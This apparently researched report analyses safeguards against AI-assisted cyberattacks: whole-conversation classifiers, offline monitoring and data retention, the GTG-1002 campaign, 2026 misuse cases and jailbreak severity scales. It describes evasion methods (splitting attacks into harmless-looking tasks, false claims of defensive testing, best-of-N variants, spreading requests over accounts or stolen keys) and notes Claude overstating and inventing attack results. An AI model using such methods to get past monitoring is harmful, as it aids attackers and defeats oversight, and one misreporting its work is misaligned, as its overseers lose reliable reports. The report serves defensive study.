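Mo and colleagues adapted an existing safety classifier to read whole conversations, using 800 attack conversations that they labelled safe until the flawed code appeared and unsafe from then on. They then ran RedCoder against three models, with the classifier reading either one exchange at a time or the whole conversation so far. The table gives the percentage of conversations that still produced insecure code.

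| Target model | No classifier | One exchange at a time | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.4 | 39.4 | 20.2 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 61.2 | 61.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.3 | 64.3 | 54.7 |

Checking one exchange at a time barely helped. Checking the whole conversation cut the rate by more than half for CodeGemma, but by only about a sixth for Qwen2.5-Coder. The classifier's training also mattered. In a separate test on 500 successful attack conversations, the adapted classifier detected 69%, compared with 16% for Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier from Meta.

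These figures probably overstate how well the classifier would do against a new attacker, because the attack conversations it trained on came from the same system that produced RedCoder. The classifier learned to spot conversations heading towards insecure code. Someone who splits a break-in into harmless-looking requests might never ask for insecure code, so the results don't show that the classifier would detect this kind of attack.

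Mo and colleagues don't report how often the classifier interrupts honest programmers. The training examples they added give little reason to think it rarely does, because even the "safe" ones were the opening turns of attacks, not ordinary work. An honest session about passwords or database queries could look much like those opening turns.

The false-alarm rate would have to be very low. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack and the classifier detects 69% of attacks. For even half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 7 in 10,000 honest sessions.

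Long sessions make that harder to achieve, because the classifier checks the conversation again after every turn. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of 50-turn sessions with honest users would trigger at least one. Real errors tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the actual share would be lower, but a false-alarm rate that seems excellent for a single message can still be unacceptable for an agent that runs for hours.

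Kumar and Maple recommend monitoring the whole session and inspecting both the agent's messages and the files it writes. Inspecting files should help when the harmful material never appears in the chat, but security teams keep many legitimate files that look alarming. A fair test of either measure would need sessions with honest users that are as long and technical as the attacks, including some in which a maintainer finds a flaw, writes an input that triggers it and confirms that the patch works.

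## How are bypasses and misuse found after release?

A classifier that reads a whole session can still miss an attacker who spreads the work over several sessions or accounts. To find that attacker, a developer has to keep the traffic for a while and examine the sessions together. Anthropic calls this offline monitoring and treats it as a layer separate from refusal training, access limits and classifiers.

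### Blocking now and reviewing later

A classifier has to decide while the user waits, using only the information available at that moment. Later review can take hours, involve slower models and human investigators, and compare one request with thousands of others. By then the user already has the answer, so review can stop a campaign partway through but can't take back an exploit.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. If a classifier has an independent 99% chance of blocking each variation, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^300), even though the classifier blocks about 297. Any one blocked request could pass for an ordinary false positive, but nearly 300 from one account look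 like an attack, because an honest programmer would have given up much sooner.

If the attacker divides the 300 requests among 100 accounts, each account sends only three. The reviewer then has to work out that the accounts are connected before seeing any pattern.

### What Anthropic keeps and who can read it

Since 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 launched, Anthropic has required that prompts and answers for its most capable models be kept for 30 days. The rule affected organizations with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't keep what they send or receive. It changed nothing for users of Anthropic's consumer apps, whose conversations the company already kept.

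By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it longer. An attacker who waits five weeks between steps could therefore escape this kind of review if nothing flagged the first step.

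Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found data retention hard to accept. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts when another company begins holding its data. Some businesses also restrict who may see legally privileged material or drug-safety reports. Anthropic had conceded in June that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers".

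On 1 September, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic plans to phase in the system during the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

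*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat under pressure from business customers, after OpenAI had adopted zero retention. Its headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still requires 30 days of retention for Fable 5.1 unless Anthropic has expressly authorized an exception.

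In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse, yet it can do little more than that for customers with the temporary exception. A bank's employees probably wouldn't run an espionage campaign through its account, but someone who had stolen its credentials might.

Warning the customer should work well against a thief, since the customer wants to stop the theft, but it would work badly if the customer were the attacker, so much depends on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the automated systems can connect activity across different customers' storage, which would be necessary to track an attacker who uses several stolen accounts.

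### From a warning to a ban

Once investigators confirm misuse, Anthropic and OpenAI typically ban the accounts and share what they learned with other companies or the authorities. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards or investigators had identified these accounts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, were used for offensive tooling such as malware.

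OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The two totals don't show which company catches more, because one network can include many accounts and OpenAI's figure also covers scams and political influence campaigns.

Neither total is a detection rate, because a count of bans leaves out attackers nobody noticed. A developer could estimate the rate by having red-teamers run mock campaigns from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring team, then recording how many the team caught and how long each detection took. The false-alarm rate needs a separate check, since some banned users may have been professional testers with permission.

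Investigators can use evidence that a classifier doesn't have. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts used to develop malware, including programs for stealing passwords. OpenAI linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* adds that Russian-language operators asked for coding help one step at a time after the model blocked their direct requests. Each step might look innocent alone, but asking for the pieces after a refusal is much more suspicious.

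### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

GTG-1002, the campaign that Linder and colleagues cite as a real case of small contributions adding up, is also the best documented example of what review after the fact can and can't do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

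The attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. They had also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, passed them to several instances of Claude and tracked progress. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instances didn't receive the wider plan.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from scanning to exploitation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

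Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. It says the attack's sustained nature led to its detection but doesn't name the exact signal. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second. No person could type that fast, but the pace alone couldn't have proved an attack, because a legitimate company's coding agents can also work faster than any person.

Anthropic doesn't give a date for the first malicious request, so the time to detection is unknown. The ten days mentioned in its account cover the investigation that followed detection. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the operators took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. This suggests the logs cover weeks of activity, though some of it may have happened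 during the investigation.

During those ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with authorities. By then the attackers had broken into a handful of targets. Anthropic's report says about 30 organizations were targeted, while CyberScoop's article gives 30 or more as the number breached. At one technology company, Claude searched internal databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value to intelligence services. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Bans don't remove access that attackers already have, so the warnings to victims probably mattered more at that point.

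Critics mainly disputed how autonomous and new the campaign was. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that the attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. Klein partly conceded the point about autonomy, telling CyberScoop that building the software around Claude was the hardest part and that people did it. He still thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. The 80% to 90% figure leaves out the work of building that software, so it can be accurate for the attacks themselves and still mislead about the whole effort.

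Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated the results of its attacks and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check everything it reported. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work.

Critics also said that outsiders couldn't verify Anthropic's account or make much use of it. The company published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an attacker's internet addresses, that let other organizations check whether the same group has attacked them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that other possible victims therefore had no way to tell whether they had been attacked. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others. That helped the recipients but not other victims. Jen Easterly, a former director of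 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually accelerated and how often people had to step in.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that AI has transformed espionage, but they matter less to what the case shows about safeguards. If Anthropic's account is right, its protections during the conversation failed for long enough to allow several break-ins, and its monitoring then uncovered the campaign even though the individual requests looked routine. The safeguards of September 2025 were weaker than those on Fable 5. Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers and starting work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

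### What attackers did with coding agents in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that the way of working the company saw in GTG-1002 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Four of the company's cases involve extensive use of coding agents.

| Case | Who | What the AI did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Rebuilt malware when security products detected it; helped run phishing and break-ins | More than 20 organizations targeted; over 300,000 national identity records stolen from one agency |
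| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | Searched for flaws and wrote exploits around the clock | About 50 organizations targeted; student data and citizen records taken |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Searched for exposed credentials; explored victims' systems and extracted data | More than a terabyte stolen from one technology provider |
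| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | Wrote an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw and managed other agents | About 140,000 records taken, including political opinions |

The first two cases are the most relevant to requests that look like routine programming, because defenders also take detected malware apart and maintainers also search for flaws and test them. GTG-10007 used one automated process to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic describes these findings only as possible, so fewer may work in an attack.

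Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5 or the Mythos models. That fits its claim that the new safeguards deter attackers, but the evidence is limited. Fable 5 had been available for only about nine weeks when the reporting period ended in August. Attackers may also have stayed with older models that already met their needs, or used Fable 5 without Anthropic noticing.

Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones, so they can't show how common such campaigns are. OpenAI took a calmer view in October 2025, writing that attackers used AI to speed up familiar methods and didn't gain new offensive abilities from its models. The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because much of the harm in Anthropic's cases also came from using familiar methods faster and against more targets. Anthropic's later report lists indicators of compromise for several groups,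 which partly answers the complaint about GTG-1002.

Stolen API keys are a serious problem for monitoring. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software and bills that customer for its use, so requests sent with a stolen key appear to come from the customer. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

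An account's history is normally useful evidence, but it is misleading when the account's key has been stolen. If a company has used its account for ordinary programming for years, the thief's requests will seem trustworthy too. Monitoring for changes in behaviour can still help, such as when a retailer's account suddenly starts scanning other companies' networks. It helps much less if the account belongs to a security firm, which might run such scans anyway.

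The month and the three weeks are among the few public clues to how long misuse can continue. They only approximate detection times, since an owner could have cancelled a key before Anthropic noticed anything, or Anthropic could have watched for a while before acting. Another ShinyHunters break-in went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that takes days would be too late to help that victim, but it could protect later ones.

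### Reports from outsiders

Some bypasses, such as requests to repair code, look like ordinary work in user traffic, so the developer may learn of them only if someone reports them.

Anthropic already had a standing bounty for jailbreaks of its classifiers. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes payments that depend on how detailed and accurate the forbidden answers are. When Fable 5 returned in July, the company added a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start work on preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

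Reports need protection too, because a good one contains a working bypass. One of the ShinyHunters attackers appeared to collect bug reports to study targets. The same person claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted.

Other people publish their claims straight away. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a person known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model by using several AI agents to prompt it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny posted screenshots and an alleged copy of Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model.

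Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers. It also said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general, publicly available information. Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. No independent party appears to have examined the claim or Anthropic's reply.

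### Repairing a bypass

Once a developer has a credible report, the repair involves several steps. Anthropic's public accounts cover most of them, though not always with figures.

1. The developer reproduces the finding. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one success or failure isn't enough. With Fable 5, the developer also has to check which model answered, because a blocked request may go to Opus 4.8.
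2. It tries the same task on other models. If weaker ones do equally well without a bypass, the repair is less urgent. Anthropic did this with the Amazon finding.
3. It retrains the classifier on examples of the technique, ideally together with harmless requests that look similar.
4. It runs the same attacks against the old and new versions. Otherwise it can't tell how much of the result comes from the repair.
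5. It measures how many more honest requests the new version blocks.
6. It watches for variants, both in new traffic and in the traffic it has kept.

In the fourth step, a developer needs about 300 independent attempts, all of them blocked, to be 95% confident that a technique succeeds less than 1% of the time. This number comes from the formula used earlier for red-teaming.

Fixing false positives takes much the same work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules for a classifier that blocked too much harmless biology. Anthropic asked experts for comments, wrote new training data based on the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The company had deliberately launched with a very broad classifier and says waiting for a better one would have delayed the model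 by weeks or months.

Retained traffic is especially useful in the last step because the developer can check whether anyone used a bypass before a researcher reported it. Amazon's report arrived within days of Fable 5's launch, so 30 days of data would have covered the whole period since release. Anthropic didn't say in its posts whether it searched that data for the repair request. A search might not have been very informative, since honest programmers send requests like "fix this code" all the time. A jailbreak with a distinctive form would be much easier to trace.

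### Traffic that no single developer sees

How much a developer can see of its model's use also depends on where the model runs. Claude is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud provider. An attacker who uses both leaves part of the record with each, and Anthropic's retention page doesn't explain whether anyone can combine the parts.

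Resellers can hide the user altogether. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic may then see only the account that forwards the requests. If it bans that account, it cuts off many customers who have done nothing wrong, and the attacker can go elsewhere.

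Misuse is hardest to find with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If attackers run one on their own computers, its developer has no traffic to review and no accounts to ban. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that the GTG-1002 group had used Claude, since a state-backed group could use a private model and companies like Anthropic were likely to detect the attackers. She suspected that they wanted publicity. They may also have wanted the better model and accepted the risk of losing some accounts.

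OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. An attacker could run the openly malicious steps on a private model and send only the difficult programming to a monitored one. Trajectory Labs did something similar in its tests of Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had the transcripts and could see how the steps fit together. With a real attacker, Anthropic would have only the requests sent to Claude.

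## How serious is a given bypass?

Developers learn of more bypasses than they can fix at once, so they need a way to compare them when deciding which to fix first and whether any justifies taking a model offline. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it noted that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and it published a draft of one. An industry body published its own version in November.

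### Why a count says little about danger

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from publicly documented jailbreak techniques, and experts guided the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cyberattacks. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

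The gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none is good evidence that some safeguards are much harder to beat than others. The difference between Grok's 448 and Gemini's 249 is harder to interpret, because the totals depend on how FAR.AI searched. On Grok, random attacks succeeded about 6% of the time and produced 63 jailbreaks, while expert-guided attacks succeeded about 77% of the time and produced 385. If FAR.AI had run twice as many expert-guided attacks, Grok's total would probably have been several hundred higher with no change in its safeguards. The cost of finding a first working jailbreak is more informative. FAR.AI puts it at roughly $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini and more than $14,200 for the two models it did not jailbreak.

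Finding zero universal jailbreaks isn't conclusive either. FAR.AI found none on two models, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those two models, to help with cyberattacks.

A count of bypasses also leaves out what the attacker gains. Two models could have the same number of bypasses even if one gave textbook answers and the other gave expert help. The Amazon finding was a single bypass, which AI Frontiers calls "alleged" and "narrow." If officials were right about the abilities it unlocked, it was more serious than hundreds of bypasses that produce textbook answers.

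People who manage software flaws have a similar problem, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score of up to 10 to help defenders decide what to fix first. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* explains that the score reflects both a flaw's impact and how easily someone can exploit it. Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that many Java programs use, scored the maximum of 10. Attackers could use it to steal data or install ransomware, and IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it.

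According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modelled its draft scale on CVSS and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. This means Amazon is helping to write the scale for judging findings like its own. Anthropic says it wants developers and governments to be able to discuss a jailbreak in consistent terms. They had no such terms in June, when Anthropic described minor vulnerabilities and David Sacks described a cyberweapon.

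The idea of scoring jailbreaks was not new. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, already had a formula, which it explains in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × retargeting + 0.30 × fidelity)

Each term is a fraction between 0 and 1. The first two are the shares of AI companies and of models that the technique defeats. Retargeting is the share of subject areas an attacker can adapt the technique to, and fidelity is roughly how well the answers supply the forbidden content. In 0DIN's example, a technique defeats 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, can be adapted to 2 of 3 subject areas, and has 80% fidelity, which gives a score of 6.95.

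The formula reasonably measures how widely a technique works, but it has no term for what the attacker could get elsewhere. A technique that worked on every model and subject would score 10 even if a library book contained all the answers.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 16 times as serious as a medium one.

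Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What reviewers assess | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No further | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different ones |
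| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill it takes to get from the technique to a running attack | A lot of skilled human work | The model does nearly everything |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that takes an experienced prompt-writer days to operate, but then produces an exploit that few professionals could write, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

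Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. If a model reports 100 possible flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three. Claude's invented results in the GTG-1002 campaign would have counted against a high score for the same reason.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level if they think it underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. A narrow and unreliable technique might still reveal a new critical flaw in widely used software. The weakness might have no quick repair, or the jailbreak might be much worse in combination with others that haven't been fixed.

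The one-way rule is sensible because a developer is more likely to want its product rated too low than too high. However, the rule takes effect only after the rating is calculated. A developer can avoid it by successfully arguing that the capability gain is zero, because then no calculation takes place.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three imaginary scenarios in which a jailbreak makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw. The model does essentially the same thing in all three, but the jailbreak's severity differs. Two scenarios take place in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw, so the jailbreak is fairly serious. The third takes place today, when every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

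IBM still lists Log4Shell with a CVSS score of 10. The score still applies because CVSS describes the flaw, and a server running the old version is as vulnerable as it was in 2021. Anthropic's scale instead describes what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options, so a jailbreak rating makes sense only with a date and a list of the tools that reviewers compared the jailbreak with.

Those options can improve quickly. IBM dates the discovery of Log4Shell to November 2021 and the patch to December. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in November would have told an attacker something hardly anyone knew, but a few weeks later the same answer would have contained only public information.

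### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework is meant to give all developers one way to rate cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

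The framework has two categories. Severity covers capability gain and capability scope, and likelihood covers ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Reviewers score each of the four components from 0 to 3 and combine the two categories into a rating from low to critical. These are the main differences from Anthropic's draft, as Tom's Hardware describes the framework:

| | Anthropic's draft, July | Forum's version 1.0, November |
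|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four axes | Four components in two categories |
| Highest capability gain | 4: expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts | 3: attacks like those of the same model without safeguards |
| No capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Limits the rest of the rating; ordinary policies still apply |
| Lowest breadth or scope | Works on one vulnerability | Works on one action or target and can't be adapted |
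| Hardest to discover | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter's secrecy | Very high computing costs, privileged access or special infrastructure |

The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The ceiling keeps a jailbreak that is easy, public and useless from getting a high rating, and the floor presumably keeps a very dangerous one from getting a low rating just because it is hard to find or use.

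For example, a jailbroken model might help someone flood a website with traffic. Criminal services already sell such attacks, so the capability gain is zero unless the model's version is better than what the attacker could buy. The Forum stresses that zero gain doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers should ignore it.

The Forum's top score for capability gain is probably easier to test than Anthropic's, because a developer can run the same tasks on its own model with the safeguards off. But the Forum's lowest and highest scores use different comparisons. A zero means the jailbroken model is no better than other tools, and a three means it is about as capable as it would be without safeguards. A complete bypass of a weak model could fit both descriptions. It should presumably score zero, since the framework is meant for jailbreaks that add something beyond what other tools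 offer.

Secrecy may also affect the score differently in the two versions. Under Anthropic's draft, the Amazon technique would have scored low for discoverability if a trusted reporter had kept it confidential, and high once newspapers had printed it. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's version bases the score on the cost and access needed to find a technique, so a simple repair request would have scored high from the start. The Forum's approach seems better for a technique that other people are likely to find on their own.

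The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks.

### Scoring "fix this code"

The table below gives unofficial, illustrative scores for the Amazon technique on the Forum's four components. One column shows the scores if weaker models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and the other shows them if the request led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models would miss.

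| Component | Weaker models could do the same | Only Fable 5 could find the flaws | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 | Finding rare flaws is valuable, but the attacker still needs an exploit |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | Works on many files, but mostly for one kind of task |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | Anyone can type it, but a patch is not an attack |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 3 | Programmers make such requests every day |
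| Total | 5 | 7 | |

The totals are close, which is why capability gain needs to be able to cap the rating. In the first column, its score of zero should keep the rating at the bottom, whatever the other three scores are. The second column has no such cap. Some of the scores are debatable. For instance, ease of deployment might deserve a 2 if Fable 5 wrote the exploit demonstration by itself, but that would not change the first column's rating.

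The two cases differ even more on Anthropic's scale. If weaker models could also find the flaws, the technique is CJS-0 and reviewers don't score the other axes. If only Fable 5 could find them, the technique would have a substantial capability gain, some breadth and the highest score for discoverability, which would probably put it in the middle of the scale. Reviewers could then raise it to high or critical if one of the flaws was new, serious and in widely used software.

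Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports the first column for the flaws in Amazon's test. Nobody has published a test on harder flaws, so the second column remains possible for the technique in general. A reviewer must therefore choose whether to score what the testers obtained or what the technique could obtain. Scoring only what they obtained would give a developer low ratings whenever testers chose easy tasks. Scoring the potential would let officials assume the worst without evidence. A reviewer would do better to withhold a zero until someone has tried the technique on tasks that weaker models fail.

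### Who chooses the comparison?

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies harmonize their practices. The choice matters under both schemes because adding one stronger model to the comparison can reduce a serious rating to zero.

Reviewers first need to decide whether to include other jailbroken models in the baseline. An attacker who can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58 has little reason to spend weeks on Fable 5 to get help of the same quality. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI makes the related point that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can access. On this view, the baseline should include jailbroken models because attackers could realistically use them.

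Comparing a bypassed model with other available models would let developers excuse their own failures by pointing to their competitors'. If one technique defeated the safeguards of every leading model, each developer could rate its severity as zero because its own model adds nothing to what the others provide. Reviewers could avoid this by leaving out any help that the other models give only because of the same technique.

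It also matters whether the comparison models are open-weight. A jailbreak that scores zero only because a competitor's commercial model offers the same help would need a new score if that competitor tightened its safeguards. A zero based on an open-weight model should last, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

A developer is in some ways the best judge of its own product, because it has the transcripts and can run the model without safeguards. It also has the most to lose from a high rating, as Anthropic did in June. A common standard would make favourable scoring easier to spot, but the Forum's members are developers too. Outsiders can't check a jailbreak rating as easily as the CVSS score of a publicly documented flaw, because the evidence includes a working bypass that the developer has good reason to keep secret.

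A government tester such as CAISI or UK AISI could repeat the comparison privately, then publish the rating and the models it used. This would remove most of the conflict of interest without revealing the technique.

### Can zero-rated bypasses add up?

Suppose an attack has six steps, each of which an existing tool can do. Someone finds six narrow jailbreaks, one for each step, and reviewers rate every one zero. An attacker who used all six with a coding agent could have it carry out the whole attack with little supervision, which none of the separate tools can do. According to Jacob Klein, building software to coordinate such steps was the hardest part of the GTG-1002 campaign.

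Anthropic counts a significant speed-up for experts as capability gain. Six jailbreaks that score zero separately could therefore score well above zero as a set, even though they only save time and the attacker could have combined the existing tools anyway.

Anthropic partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise a rating when a jailbreak links with other open findings. It is unclear whether that applies to CJS-0 findings. Scoring has already stopped for those, so reviewers might never look for links. Developers could keep their zero-rated findings on file and occasionally test them together on a complete attack.

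The seriousness of a bypass also depends on where the model is used. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A bypass that produces a paragraph of advice in a chat window could lead to a break-in if the model is an agent with access to a company's systems. A rating based only on chat answers could therefore be too low for agents.

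### How open-weight models move the baseline

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. If the estimate holds for the flaws Fable 5 can find, open-weight models should be able to find them between October 2026 and January 2027. The "fix this code" technique would then move from the second column of the table to the first without any change to Fable 5.

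The estimate alone can't determine how serious a particular jailbreak is. The lag on the hardest flaws, which matter most here, may be much longer than the lag across a set of tasks. Attackers also need a model that is capable of helping and doesn't refuse.

Many open-weight models comply with harmful requests fairly often. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model broke the test's rules in its answers to 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two. The 44% probably understates what attackers can get, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to refuse less. But it doesn't measure how good the answers were, and a model that complies but can't find the flaw adds nothing to the baseline.

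A lead of a few months over open-weight models can still be worth protecting. Attackers could do a lot of damage in the four months before those models catch up, which is about twice the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and the WannaCry attack. Repairing a bypass is therefore most valuable soon after a model's launch. If the repair takes months, open-weight models may already provide most of the help it was meant to block.

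A bypass's score can fall without the world getting safer. If an open-weight model matches Fable 5 in January, the score for a bypass of Fable 5 may drop to zero because attackers no longer need the bypass.

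## Can developers check who is asking?

If a maintainer and a thief send identical repair requests, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. A developer can instead check people in advance. Those who prove who they are and what work they do get a model with fewer safeguards, and everyone else gets a restricted version. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for cybersecurity and expanded their programmes in the autumn of 2026.

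### From a partner list to an application form

Anthropic first chose the users itself. In April 2026 it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven outside organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. More than 40 others got access at the same time. In June Anthropic added 150 organizations, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

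When Anthropic announced that expansion, it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and that making the safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later, it released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

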